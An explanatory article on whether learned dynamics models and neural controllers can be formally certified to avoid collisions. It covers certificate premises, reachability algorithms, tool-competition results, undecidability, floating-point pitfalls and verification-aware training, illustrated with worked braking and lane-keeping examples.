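# Can learned dynamics models certify that robots and vehicles avoid collisions?

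## What a collision-avoidance certificate claims

A collision-avoidance certificate is a mathematical proof that an automatically controlled machine, such as a car, drone or robot arm, will not hit anything for a stated length of time if certain assumptions hold. When engineers know the equations that govern the machine's motion, they can base the proof on them. The proof is harder when a neural network steers the machine and the model of its motion is also learned from data.

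*Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (Shen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) surveys a decade of work on robots that move among people and vehicles. It describes policies that go straight from observation to action as fast and compact, but lists limited safety guarantees among their drawbacks. A collision-avoidance certificate is an attempt to provide the guarantee these policies lack.

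In control theory, the *state* of a machine is the list of numbers needed to predict how it will move next. For a car heading straight at an obstacle, distance and speed are enough. A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, needs twelve numbers: three for position, three for orientation, and a rate of change for each. The *controller* is the function that maps the measured state to an *action*, which is anything the controller can command, such as brake pressure, a steering angle or rotor thrust. A *learned controller* is one fitted to data, usually a neural network.

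The controller and the machine form a *closed loop*. In a car, for example, the speed determines the braking command, the braking changes the speed, and the new speed goes back into the controller, many times a second. Safety depends on the whole loop, because the same controller may stop an empty van in time but not a loaded one. The *unsafe set* contains the states that count as a collision or another forbidden event, such as a drone tilting past a fixed angle. The *horizon* is the number of steps, or the length of time, that the certificate covers.

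### Learned models of motion

A proof about a machine's future behaviour needs a *dynamics model*, a function that predicts the next state, or its rate of change, from the present state and action. For some machines, textbook physics supplies one. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the intersection of machine learning and control, gives two reasons for learning the model from measurements: some applications have no physical model available, and in others the available model misses complicated behaviour. A common design adds a learned correction to a known equation, so that the data only have to account for what the equation misses.

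Learned dynamics models come in several kinds. A neural network predicts the next state from the current state and action. A neural differential equation uses a network to compute the state's rate of change, which a numerical solver integrates over time. A Gaussian process starts from an assumption about how similar the motion is at nearby points, and outputs a prediction with a measure of its uncertainty. A latent world model compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how it will change.

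Neural network training usually minimises the squared difference between predicted and recorded next states, averaged over the recorded data. The resulting model is accurate on average in the conditions where the data were collected, but a safety proof needs a limit on the error at every step of a future drive. A model's own estimate of its uncertainty does not automatically provide that limit. Schoellig and colleagues give the example of a car crossing wavy ground, with a gap in the middle of the height measurements. A model built from the right family of repeating waves predicted the missing stretch well and gave a reliable margin of uncertainty. With the wrong family, or with badly chosen settings in a Gaussian process, the prediction can be wrong and its margin of uncertainty too small.

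### Four premises and a conclusion

The true state at step k is x(k), the controller is π, and the learned model is m. The model predicts that the next state will be m(x(k), π(x(k))), and the real next state x(k+1) differs from this prediction by an error e(k). This error includes the effects of anything the model leaves out, such as wind, friction, or sensor noise that makes the controller respond to a slightly wrong state. The engineer assumes that every such error lies in a set E, called the *error set*.

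A program takes a set X₀ of allowed starting states and computes sets R(0), R(1), ..., R(K), where K is the horizon. The *reachable set* at step k is the set of all states the machine could be in at that step. It is usually too complicated to compute exactly, so each R(k) is meant to be an *over-approximation*, a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more.

The certificate is a deductive argument from four premises:

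- The error premise: in operation, e(k) lies in E at every step.
- The computation premise: R(k) contains every state that the model and the error set allow after k steps from X₀.
- The separation premise: none of the sets R(0) to R(K) touches the unsafe set.
- The description premise: the true starting state lies in X₀, and the unsafe set includes every real collision.

The conclusion is that no collision occurs within the horizon. By the description premise, the machine starts in X₀. By the error premise, each real step equals the model's prediction plus some member of E, so after k steps the machine is in a state that the model and the error set allow. By the computation premise, that state lies in R(k). By the separation premise, it is outside the unsafe set, which includes every real collision, so the machine has not collided. The same holds for every k up to K.

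A proof that proceeds in discrete time steps covers only the instants at those steps. With a step of 0.1 seconds, a car at 10 m/s travels one metre between steps. The engineer must therefore either enlarge the unsafe set enough to rule out a collision in between or use a method that bounds the motion over the whole interval.

A computer can check the separation premise by comparing sets. The computation premise requires an algorithm with a correctness proof and a program that implements it faithfully. Calculation alone cannot establish the other two premises, because they concern the actual car and road. Engineers derive error sets from assumptions about how smoothly the motion varies or from samples of measured errors, and both methods require further assumptions.

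An argument with a false premise can still be valid, meaning that its conclusion would follow if its premises were true, but it gives no reason to believe that conclusion. Similarly, Schoellig and colleagues state that each guarantee of stability, the property that a system settles near its target, holds only under its own assumptions about the system and its uncertainty.

Published certificates do not always state all four premises. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train controllers for simulated cars and quadrotors and prove that, from every state in a starting region, the closed loop stays in the safe set for K steps. Their law of motion is a neural network, which the proof treats as known and exact, so E contains only zero. They argue that such networks can represent many known systems "exactly or approximately",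 and the simplification is reasonable for a study of how to train verifiable controllers. An approximation alone is not enough to certify a real drone, however. One would have to measure how far the drone departs from the network, include that difference in E, and run the proof again with larger sets, which might then touch an obstacle.

### A car that brakes for an obstacle

A car travels at 10 m/s (36 km/h) with an obstacle 13 m ahead, and its controller immediately applies full braking. The learned model predicts a deceleration of 5 m/s². The engineer adds an error set of plus or minus 1 m/s², so the certificate covers any actual deceleration between 4 and 6 m/s².

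A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v stops after a distance of v²/(2b). The model's central prediction gives 100/10 = 10 m. The worst case in the error set, 4 m/s², gives 100/8 = 12.5 m, which the car reaches after 2.5 seconds. Even if the deceleration varies during the stop, the car stops within 12.5 m as long as the deceleration never falls below 4 m/s². The obstacle is at 13 m, so the computed set stays half a metre clear of the unsafe set. The separation premise therefore holds, and the engineer can certify the car.

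Now the road is wet, and the real deceleration is 3 m/s². The car needs 100/6 = 16.7 m to stop, which is more than the distance available. It hits the obstacle about 1.8 seconds after the brakes come on, still moving at 4.7 m/s (17 km/h). The prediction was off by 2 m/s², but the error set allowed for only 1 m/s², so the error premise was false. The calculation is still correct, because it shows only that a car braking at between 4 and 6 m/s² stops within 12.5 m. It could not have revealed the problem in advance, because the state includes only distance and speed, with no information about the road surface.

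The car can avoid a crash even when the certificate's premise is false. If new tyres let the car brake at 7 m/s², the error again falls outside the error set, but the car stops after 7.1 m. On the wet road, the car would also have stopped short of an obstacle 20 m away. The certificate guarantees neither outcome, because its premise is false in both cases.

The other premises can also fail in this example. The description premise fails if the speedometer reads slightly low. At a true speed of 10.2 m/s, 2% above the assumed one, the car is outside the starting set and uses up the half metre of clearance, so it reaches the obstacle. The computation premise fails if a program tries only decelerations of 5 and 6 m/s² and reports a worst stopping distance of 10 m. The program would pass the car for an obstacle at 11 m, although the error set includes a deceleration of 4 m/s², at which the car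 needs 12.5 m. A delay of a twentieth of a second between the command and the brakes engaging also adds half a metre to the stopping distance. The model leaves out this delay, so that failure belongs to the error premise.

The obvious way to cover the wet road is to widen the error set to plus or minus 2 m/s². The range then includes the wet road's 3 m/s², but the worst-case stopping distance rises to 16.7 m and the computed set reaches the obstacle. The engineer can no longer certify the car at 10 m/s, even on a dry day when it would stop in 10 m, so a failure to certify does not prove that the car is unsafe. The engineer can certify the car again only if it approaches at about 8.8 m/s or less. Wider error sets make the error premise easier to believe but the separation premise harder to satisfy, and much of the technical work in this field is aimed at easing that conflict.

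The certificate's horizon also matters. If the obstacle is 10 m away and the certificate covers only one second, the proof succeeds because the car travels at most 8 m in that time. But if the brakes deliver 4 m/s², the car ends that second 2 m from the obstacle, still moving at 6 m/s, and needs another 4.5 m to stop. As Schoellig and colleagues point out, a state can satisfy every constraint at one moment and still leave no way to avoid a later violation. In the original example, a horizon of 2.5 seconds is long enough because the car has stopped by then. A drone in flight or a car in traffic has no such natural end point.

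### Test records, average rates and regulatory approval

A test record lists runs and their outcomes. Wu and colleagues collected both test results and proofs for the same controllers, so the two can be compared directly. In one of their simulations, a quadrotor moves in a vertical plane among five fixed obstacles. They sampled ten million points from the starting region to measure how often each controller stayed safe. One comparison controller, trained with a method called CAP, stayed safe in 99.5% of cases, both over 50 steps and over a full episode of 500. The verification software proved this controller safe over 50 steps for 0% of the starting region, and could prove safety for the whole region over at most three steps.

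The 0% does not mean that the controller usually crashes, because the software works with over-approximations, which can overlap an obstacle that the quadrotor itself would miss. The 99.5% is not a proof, even a weak one. Ten million safe runs from independent random starts would show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a collision is below about three in ten million for further starts drawn in the same way, but there could still be a small pocket of starting states from which a collision is certain. A certificate rules out such pockets, as long as its premises hold.

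A test on a real car, however, has the advantage of needing no dynamics model or error set, because it uses the real brakes and the real road. One emergency stop on a wet road would have exposed the problem that the braking certificate missed, but a thousand stops on a dry road would not have. A certificate with an error set based on those dry-road stops would have missed it too.

A low average collision rate is also a weaker claim than a certificate because it can hide conditions in which the controller always crashes. In reinforcement learning, where a controller improves by trial and error, designers often assign a cost to each violation and require the expected total cost to stay below a budget. Schoellig and colleagues describe this as trading a strict guarantee for one about probabilities or long-run averages. Suppose that one emergency stop in a thousand happens on a wet road, and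 that the controller crashes on every wet stop but never on a dry one. Its collision rate is 0.1%, which is within a budget of 0.2%. A budget of zero would rule out this controller in theory, but training can only estimate the expected cost from sampled runs. Wu and colleagues set the budget to zero, but for this reason they label the constraint "empirically satisfied" and separate it from the one they verify mathematically.

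Regulatory approval is a legal decision about a whole vehicle, and it applies a broader standard than a collision-avoidance certificate does. On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists simulation, track tests and road trials as ways to show this, with monitoring continuing after the vehicles enter service. The central document is a safety case, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as a set of claims, arguments and evidence that an authority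 reviews, in place of fixed test procedures. The binding version, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. A treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives member countries six months to object, and more than a fifth of them must object to block it. A manufacturer could include a collision-avoidance certificate in its safety case, but reviewers would still need separate evidence that the error and description premises hold on the roads where the car will drive.

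## Computing every state a learned controller can reach

A simulator moves one state forward in time. *Forward reachability*, the standard way to establish the computation premise, moves a whole set of states forward at once. A program starts from X₀, which must itself be clear of the unsafe set, and computes R(1), R(2) and so on up to the horizon K. Each step has four parts:

1. Bound the controller: find a set that contains the action π(x) for every state x in R(k).
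2. Apply the dynamics model: find a set that contains m(x, π(x)) for every x in R(k).
3. Add the error set: add every member of E to every point of that set. The result is R(k+1).
4. Compare R(k+1) with the unsafe set. If they overlap, the proof has failed. Otherwise, continue with the next step.

If R(k) contains every state possible at step k, then R(k+1) contains every state possible one step later. A method is *sound* if, under its assumptions, it never declares an unsafe case safe. Forward reachability is sound as long as its approximations only add states. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) defines the problem in nearly this form, with an explicit error set and a separate unsafe set for each time step, so obstacles can move.

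The first two parts are the hard ones. The exact set of outputs a neural network can produce from a box of inputs can consist of a huge number of flat-sided pieces, so most programs replace that set with a simpler shape that contains it. The choice of shape largely determines whether a proof succeeds.

### Interval arithmetic and lost dependency

The simplest shape is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each number in the state. Interval arithmetic computes with the limits:

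- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]

A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a number z, then applies an activation function. The most common one, the ReLU, returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. With these rules, a program can bound a network's outputs over a whole box of inputs using little more computation than running the network twice.

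However, the boxes can grow very fast. Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, let the next state be x − u, and let the controller be u = 0.5x. Each step halves the distance, so from a start in [−1, 1] the true set after k steps is [−0.5ᵏ, 0.5ᵏ]. Interval arithmetic first bounds u within [−0.5, 0.5], and then bounds x − u within [−1, 1] − [−0.5, 0.5] = [−1.5, 1.5]. The upper limit of 1.5 combines x = 1 with u = −0.5, but the controller outputs −0.5 only when x = −1. Because the calculation doesn't track how the action depends on the state, its limits grow by a factor of 1.5 at every step. After ten steps they are about ±58, while the true limits are about ±0.001.

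Including an error set widens the gap between the true limits and the calculated ones. If the real motion can differ from the model by up to 0.01 per step, the true limits settle near ±0.02. In the interval calculation, these errors add about 1.1 to the limits by the tenth step, because the calculation enlarges each error at every later step.

Suppose the lane ends at ±2. The interval proof fails at the second step, where the computed limit is 2.25, although the vehicle never strays beyond its starting distance of 1. The computed set overlaps the unsafe set only in states that the vehicle cannot reach. Showing that a controller is unsafe requires an actual trajectory that ends in the unsafe set. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues point out in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) that a search for such trajectories, called falsification, can prove a system unsafe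 but never safe. Verification tools can therefore return verified, falsified or unknown.

### Linear bounds on neurons

Bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of constants preserves much of the dependency. If a ReLU's input z is never negative, its output is exactly z, and if z is never positive, its output is exactly 0. Only a neuron whose input runs from some l below 0 to some u above 0 needs an approximation:

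- upper line: u(z − l)/(u − l)
- lower line: αz, for any α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Because the graph bends upwards, it never rises above the line. For l = −1 and u = 3, the line is 3(z + 1)/4. It overestimates the output most at z = 0, where it gives 0.75 instead of the true 0.

CROWN, a widely used verification algorithm, combines these lines by working backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it writes the network's output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer, then replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line. The result is a linear function of that layer's inputs. Those inputs are weighted sums of the neurons one layer earlier, so CROWN repeats the replacement layer by layer until only the state x remains. Swapping the upper and lower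 lines gives a lower bound.

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, explain why a backward pass often gives tighter results than a forward pass. A forward pass approximates each layer without considering later layers, so errors accumulate. A backward pass takes the later layers into account, and terms can cancel before the program turns them into numbers.

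The lane-keeping controller shows the effect. As a small ReLU network, 0.5x is 0.5·ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(−x). When x lies between −r and r, the upper lines of the two neurons are (x + r)/2 and (r − x)/2. With α = 0.5 for the lower lines, substitution gives

0.5x − r/4 ≤ u ≤ 0.5x + r/4.

The bounds are still written in terms of x, so the program can subtract them from x symbolically. The next state then lies within 0.5x ± r/4, and so within ±0.75r. The computed limits shrink by a quarter at each step and reach about 0.056 after ten steps. That is still far above the true value of 0.001, but the proof that the vehicle stays in its lane now succeeds.

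### Star sets and a neural emergency brake

A *star set* keeps the dependency exactly. It consists of a centre c, a list of vectors v₁ to vₘ, and linear constraints on the coefficients that combine them:

{ c + α₁v₁ + ... + αₘvₘ : Cα ≤ d }

To apply a layer's weights, a program multiplies the centre and the vectors by the weight matrix, adds the layer's constants to the centre, and leaves the constraints on α unchanged. If a ReLU's input can have either sign, the program splits the star in two by adding a constraint to each half, then sets that neuron's output to zero in the half where the input is negative.

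State and action are then functions of the same coefficients. In the lane example, x = α, with α between −1 and 1. The network cuts the star at α = 0, the action is 0.5α in both halves, and the next state is exactly 0.5α. However, each cut can double the number of stars.

Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, applied star sets to an emergency braking system. In the driving simulator CARLA, they trained a network with hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons to stop a car before it hits a stationary vehicle. Their dynamics model has two state variables, distance and speed, and a time step of 1/15 second. The controller outputs a braking force, but the model takes an acceleration as input. They trained a second network of 80 neurons to convert one to the other, so part of the dynamics model is also learned.

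The second network takes both the braking force and the speed as inputs. Interval arithmetic and an older method based on polyhedra treat these inputs as unrelated. For a car starting 97 to 97.5 m away at 25.2 to 25.5 m/s (about 91 km/h), the sets they computed became too large to use after two steps. The exact star method computed 50 steps in 831 seconds. A faster version, which encloses all the stars in a single box after each step, took 104 seconds, with almost no error for the first 45 steps.

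Tran and colleagues defined safety as keeping the time to collision longer than the time full braking would need. They proved that the car meets this condition for 60 steps, or four seconds. In a simulated run from nearly the same start, the car took 8.5 seconds to stop and came to rest 1.9 m from the obstacle, so the proof covers less than half of the manoeuvre. Full braking could still prevent a crash at the end of the four seconds, but the proof does not show that the learned controller would brake hard enough.

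Tran and colleagues also searched for the highest speed they could prove safe at each distance. Between 40 and 50 m from the obstacle it was 10 m/s, although by their own formula full braking could stop the car from over 31 m/s. Because the search ended at the first speed where the proof failed, the gap may reflect a weak controller, a loose computation, or both. The formula also assumes a deceleration of 12.5 m/s², more than ordinary road tyres usually provide. Their model's runs closely matched CARLA's, but they did not turn the remaining difference into an error set, so their proof applies only to the fitted model.

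In a second case, the controller had to keep a safe distance when a car ahead braked. The method proved a controller with five layers of 20 neurons safe for every starting position of the lead car between 90 and 110 m. For a controller with ten such layers, it returned "uncertain" throughout the range from 90 to 100 m. In random simulations, none of the four controllers tested violated the safe distance when the lead car started between 70 and 110 m, but violations occurred between 65 and 70 m. The larger network's uncertain results may therefore come from the growth of the computed sets, though simulations cannot prove that the network is safe.

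### Taylor models and motion between time steps

*Taylor models* can bound the motion over the whole interval between time steps. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of an aircraft collision-avoidance system as not fully sound because it computed reachable states only at separate instants. A Taylor model encloses a function in a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder:

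f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in the given set.

The polynomial records how the result depends on the starting state and the time. The remainder contains everything the polynomial misses.

A program can approximate the solution of a differential equation by Picard iteration. It guesses a solution, inserts the guess into the right-hand side of the equation, integrates from the starting state, and uses the result as the next guess. For example, suppose the equation is dx/dt = −x, the starting state x₀ lies in [−1, 1], and the time span is a tenth of a second. If the first guess is the constant x₀, the first round gives x₀(1 − t) and the second gives x₀(1 − t + t²/2).

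The program must then prove that a chosen remainder is large enough. It tries ±0.0002, adds this to the polynomial and runs one more round. The new remainder is at most 0.1³/6 + 0.1 × 0.0002, or about 0.00019. Because this fits inside the trial interval, the trial interval must contain the true error for the whole tenth of a second. At the end, the computed limits are about ±0.905, which is almost exactly right. In an interval calculation that left out the link between x and its rate of change, the limits would grow to about ±1.11.

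In a closed loop, the program alternates between the two kinds of bound. It uses CROWN or a similar method to bound the action when the controller reads the state, then holds that action fixed while a Taylor model follows the motion until the next reading. In high dimensions, full polynomials have so many terms that they require a lot of computation. Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, keeps only the linear terms and a limited set of quadratic ones, so that a graphics processor can handle many sets in parallel.

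DiffReach accepts learned dynamics models as well as learned controllers, and Shen and Chou report experiments with up to 72 state variables, including hardware tests. Their planning problem represents uncertainty as a box around the starting state, which is also meant to account for modelling errors. The reachable set is then computed from the learned model, with no new error added at each step. A box around the start does not in general cover an error that recurs. In the lane example, an error of 0.01 at every step leaves the vehicle up to 0.02 from the centre indefinitely, whereas the effect of any initial error dies away.

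### Splitting the starting set

Approximations are usually tighter on small sets. A program can therefore divide X₀ into pieces, compute the states reachable from each piece separately, and declare the controller safe if every piece passes. In the lane example, cutting [−1, 1] at zero makes the linear bounds exact, because each neuron is then always on or always off within each piece. With 20 equal pieces, even plain interval arithmetic lowers its limit after one step from 1.5 to 0.55, close to the true 0.5.

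The drawback is that the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each variable's range into twenty intervals gives 400 pieces for two variables, but about four quadrillion for a quadrotor's twelve. Hamilton–Jacobi methods, which compute safe starting states on a grid, face the same growth. Programs can limit it by splitting only the variables that matter most, and engineers can train a controller so that fewer splits are needed.

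### Results from the 2026 tool competition

ARCH-COMP is a yearly event in which developers run verification tools on the same problems and hardware. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's results for four tools on twelve benchmarks with neural controllers. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which resemble star sets but can be curved. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN with Taylor models, JuliaReach combines Taylor models with simpler sets for the network, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes. The table shows times in seconds for five of the benchmarks, and a dash means the report lists no result.

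| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | verified, 3.2 | verified, 2.9 | verified, 0.1 | verified, 0.5 |
| Single pendulum | verified, 4.1 | verified, 0.6 | falsified, 0.03 | verified, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown, 5.6 | verified, 67 | – | verified, 825 |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | verified, 33 | verified, 3,466 | – | unknown, 9.5 |
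| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 | – | – | unknown, 7.5 |

A verification tool can fail to prove that a safe controller is safe, as CORA did with the double pendulum. CORA returned "unknown", but CROWN-Reach proved the same controller safe after splitting the starting set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach did so with 72.

The single pendulum shows how much a result depends on the model. The benchmark's controller updates its action every 0.05 seconds, but immrax can only analyse a controller that reacts continuously. The opposite verdicts are both correct, because the pendulum reaches its target with the 0.05-second updates but misses it under continuous control.

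On the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces and almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the controller correct only from a starting region with a trillionth of the original volume, a hundred times narrower in each of six directions. No tool has solved the docking benchmark, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. CORA's simulations look stable, but the set of reachable states it computes "explodes over time". JuliaReach solved an easier version with half the range of starting speeds.

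Since the emergency-braking study, verification tools have improved greatly on problems they could already solve. In 2019, Tran and colleagues needed about 51 minutes to verify the cruise-control scenario with a controller of five layers of 20 neurons, after dividing the lead car's starting positions into ten ranges. The 2026 tools verified the same scenario with a controller of that size in about three seconds or less, though on different hardware. More recently, the gains have been mainly in speed. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) recorded better verification results than the year before and speed-ups of up to tenfold. Sasaki and colleagues found the 2026 verdicts essentially unchanged from 2025 on the same twelve benchmarks, although JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

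The controllers in these results are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and every benchmark supplies the equations of motion. Only one benchmark, a simplified car, adds an explicit error term to those equations, and that term is at most 0.0001. The competition therefore tests the computation premise only when the model error is zero or nearly zero. The tools would have to bound a second network at every step if the dynamics model were learned, and carry forward larger sets if the error set were realistic.

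### An undecidability result

All these computations stop at a fixed horizon. Schilling and Zimmermann proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that without one, no algorithm can correctly determine for every closed loop with a neural controller whether it ever reaches a given set of states.

Schilling and Zimmermann's proof makes the closed loop simulate a *two-counter machine*, which has two whole-number counters and a program whose instructions add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. A ReLU network carries out one instruction per step. Its three inputs are the two counters and the current line number. For each line, a few neurons output 1 if that line is the current one and 0 otherwise, so that only the current line's instruction takes effect. The controlled system takes the network's output as its next state. This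 loop reaches the target set exactly when the program halts, and mathematicians have long known that no algorithm can decide whether a program halts for every possible program. A network with six hidden layers and whole-number weights is enough for the proof, even with a single starting state.

The theorem rules out a universal method for unlimited time. It may still be possible to prove a particular controller safe, for example by finding an *invariant set*, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside. The theorem also doesn't apply to a fixed horizon of K steps. If the controller and the dynamics model are both ReLU networks and the starting and error sets have flat sides, the reachable set after K steps is a finite collection of flat-sided pieces, which a program can compute in principle. The computation can still take too long, because deciding whether a single pass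 through a ReLU network can produce an output in a given region is NP-complete, and every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

The difficulty does not disappear just because a car's position and speed, unlike the counters, cannot grow without limit. Schilling and Zimmermann cite an earlier undecidability result by Siegelmann and Sontag for networks whose neurons only output values between 0 and 1.

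### Rounding errors and the computation premise

The mathematics of reachability uses exact real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0, because the format cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. The answer is 1 in the 64-bit format, or in the 32-bit format if the subtraction comes first. Rounding can therefore make the computation premise false both in the program that computes the sets and in the controller, whose real output may differ from that of the network in the proof.

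Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that the problem occurs in practice. They used image classifiers and MIPVerify, a verifier meant to determine exactly whether any small change to an image can alter its classification. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no such change would alter the classification, then searched for a counterexample by making tiny random changes. They tested 64 images with five ways of computing the same network, and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases.

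CROWN did better in this test because its bounds are looser. It certified 29 of the 32 original images of handwritten digits but none of the darkened versions, where rounding could change the result. Jia and Rinard obtained a false proof from CROWN only by building a network for the purpose. However, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports counterexamples for unaltered test images, within the distance certified for each image.

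Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, planted hidden behaviour in a classifier. They added neurons that compute sums like the one above, whose results depend on the number format or the order of addition, and used those results to switch the network's answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. They then ran ten verifier set-ups on four altered networks, one with a switch that depends on the number format and three with switches that depend on the order of addition. All ten set-ups missed the format switch and the hardest of the order switches, although none of the eight computing environments they tried triggered that order switch.

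Even a carefully programmed verifier can miss outputs. Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic can correctly bound a network's exact output, yet the deployed network can produce a value outside those bounds when it adds the same numbers in a different order. Bounds are reliable if the verifier follows the deployed program's order of operations, number format and rounding rules, but graphics processors often change the order from one run to the next.

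Neither team tested a closed loop, and both deliberately searched for the worst case. An engineer with no reason to suspect sabotage can treat the controller's rounding as another bounded error. *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026) bounds this error for a cruise controller with three state variables, using a tool that computes guaranteed worst-case rounding errors. The bound is 0.0000174 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.146 in 16-bit arithmetic.

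Suppose these errors applied to the deceleration, in m/s², of the car that brakes from 10 m/s at no less than 4 m/s² with an obstacle 13 m ahead. The 32-bit error would lengthen the worst-case stopping distance of 12.5 m by about 0.05 mm. The 16-bit error would lengthen it to 12.97 m, using up nearly all of the half-metre margin.

Small onboard computers often use such low-precision formats to save time and energy. Yet *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* notes that current reachability analysis assumes real-valued arithmetic rather than the fixed-point numbers common in embedded controllers. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, address this gap by proving that a controller stays safe despite bounded errors in sensing, computation and actuation. The established remedy for rounding errors in the reachability program itself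 is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that rounding, like the method's other approximations, can only add states.

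## Training controllers and models so that they can be verified

Verification tools often fail to prove that a safe controller is safe, because the sets of states they compute grow faster than the sets the system can actually reach. Two remedies are to use a tool that computes tighter sets, or to train the network so that its computed sets stay small enough for the proof to succeed.

### Why ordinary training gives loose bounds

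Ordinary training scores a network only on its outputs, and very different weights can produce the same outputs. The lane-keeping controller u = 0.5x, for instance, equals 0.5·ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(−x), and linear bounds on that network are tight enough to prove that the vehicle stays in its lane. The same controller also equals

2.5·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(−x).

Both networks output the same action for every x, so they get the same reward and test results. But to compute an upper limit on the action, CROWN replaces the first term with its upper line and the second with its lower line, so the two no longer cancel. Even with the best choice of α, the computed limits grow by a quarter at every step and pass the edge of the lane at ±2 by the fourth step. A program could merge two exact copies of a neuron, but neurons that partly cancel in a trained network are rarely exact copies.

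Computed reachable sets tend to overestimate the true ones more when networks are larger. Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) compared networks of different sizes in *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*. The larger networks imitated expert data better and had smaller true reachable sets, but their computed reachable sets were bigger. For one network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed set grew without limit while the actual trajectories stayed bounded.

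### Adding the reachable set to the loss

Training adjusts a network's weights so as to lower a single number, the loss. To make the network easier to verify, engineers add a second term:

loss = task loss + λ × bound loss

The task loss measures how badly the network does its job. The bound loss measures how large the computed reachable set is, or how far it overlaps the unsafe set. The constant λ sets the balance between the two.

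Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Verification in the Loop*, developed an early version of this approach for controllers, using known equations of motion. Their safety score is the squared distance between the computed reachable set and the unsafe set. If the sets overlap, the score is instead the negative of the overlap's size. To learn how to improve the score, they shifted the controller's weights slightly one way and then the other, recomputed the reachable set each time, and compared the results.

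One of their tests was a car closing on a slower vehicle. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm produced a small neural network that kept its distance in 499 of 500 simulated runs. The one failure means the controller was unsafe, but the verifier could not show this. The sets it computed grew too large after about ten steps, and it returned "unknown". Training with verification in the loop produced a verified controller after about 60 updates. The comparison is uneven because the verified controller was a linear formula with only two weights, not a neural network.

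Neural controllers were much harder to train. For a network with only two hidden neurons, each update took about a minute and a half. When Wang and colleagues tried to train a neural cruise controller over 75 steps, the computed sets were so loose that changing the weights could leave them unchanged, which gave no indication of how to adjust the weights. They settled for a network that avoids the unsafe set for the first six steps, followed by a linear controller for the next 50.

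Later methods do not need trial shifts. CROWN computes its bounds from the network's weights by simple arithmetic, so the chain rule gives the effect of every weight on every bound in one backward pass, as it does for an ordinary loss.

### Training one step further at a time

Wu and colleagues used such bounds to train the simulated car and quadrotor controllers whose proofs and test records differed so sharply from those of ordinary controllers. They begin with a controller that an existing safe reinforcement learning method has already trained, and divide the starting region into a grid of cells. For each cell, the bound loss measures the overlap between the computed set and the obstacle. If the obstacle occupies the interval [a, b] and the computed limits are l and u, the cost is

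max(u − a, 0) × max(b − l, 0).

If an obstacle spans 2 to 3 and the computed limits are 0 and 2.25, the penalty is (2.25 − 2) × (3 − 0) = 0.75. It falls to zero once training lowers the upper limit below 2.

Training on the full horizon from the start would fail because bounds over 50 steps of an untuned controller are too loose to be informative. Wu and colleagues therefore train in phases. Phase k continues until the verifier can prove the controller safe at step k from every cell, or until it reaches a limit on attempts. Each success keeps the sets small at the start of the next phase.

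Changing the weights to fix step 30 can invalidate the proof for step 12. To prevent this, the program records every cell whose computed set came close to the unsafe set, and the step at which this happened. The loss in later phases includes these cells as well as the ones that currently fail.

The third ingredient saves memory and time. Differentiating a bound over k steps requires storing the whole chain of k copies of the controller and the dynamics network. Wu and colleagues cut the chain into segments, use the computed box at the end of one segment as the starting set of the next, and differentiate only through the last segment. This reduced the time for 20 rounds of training from 186 seconds to 25 for lane following over 20 steps, and from 404 seconds to 50 for a quadrotor in three dimensions over eight steps. But each restart from a box discards information about how the state variables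 depend on one another. Segments of several steps lose less of this information than single steps would. They also make it less likely that training settles on a controller that is safe at step k but already heading for an obstacle.

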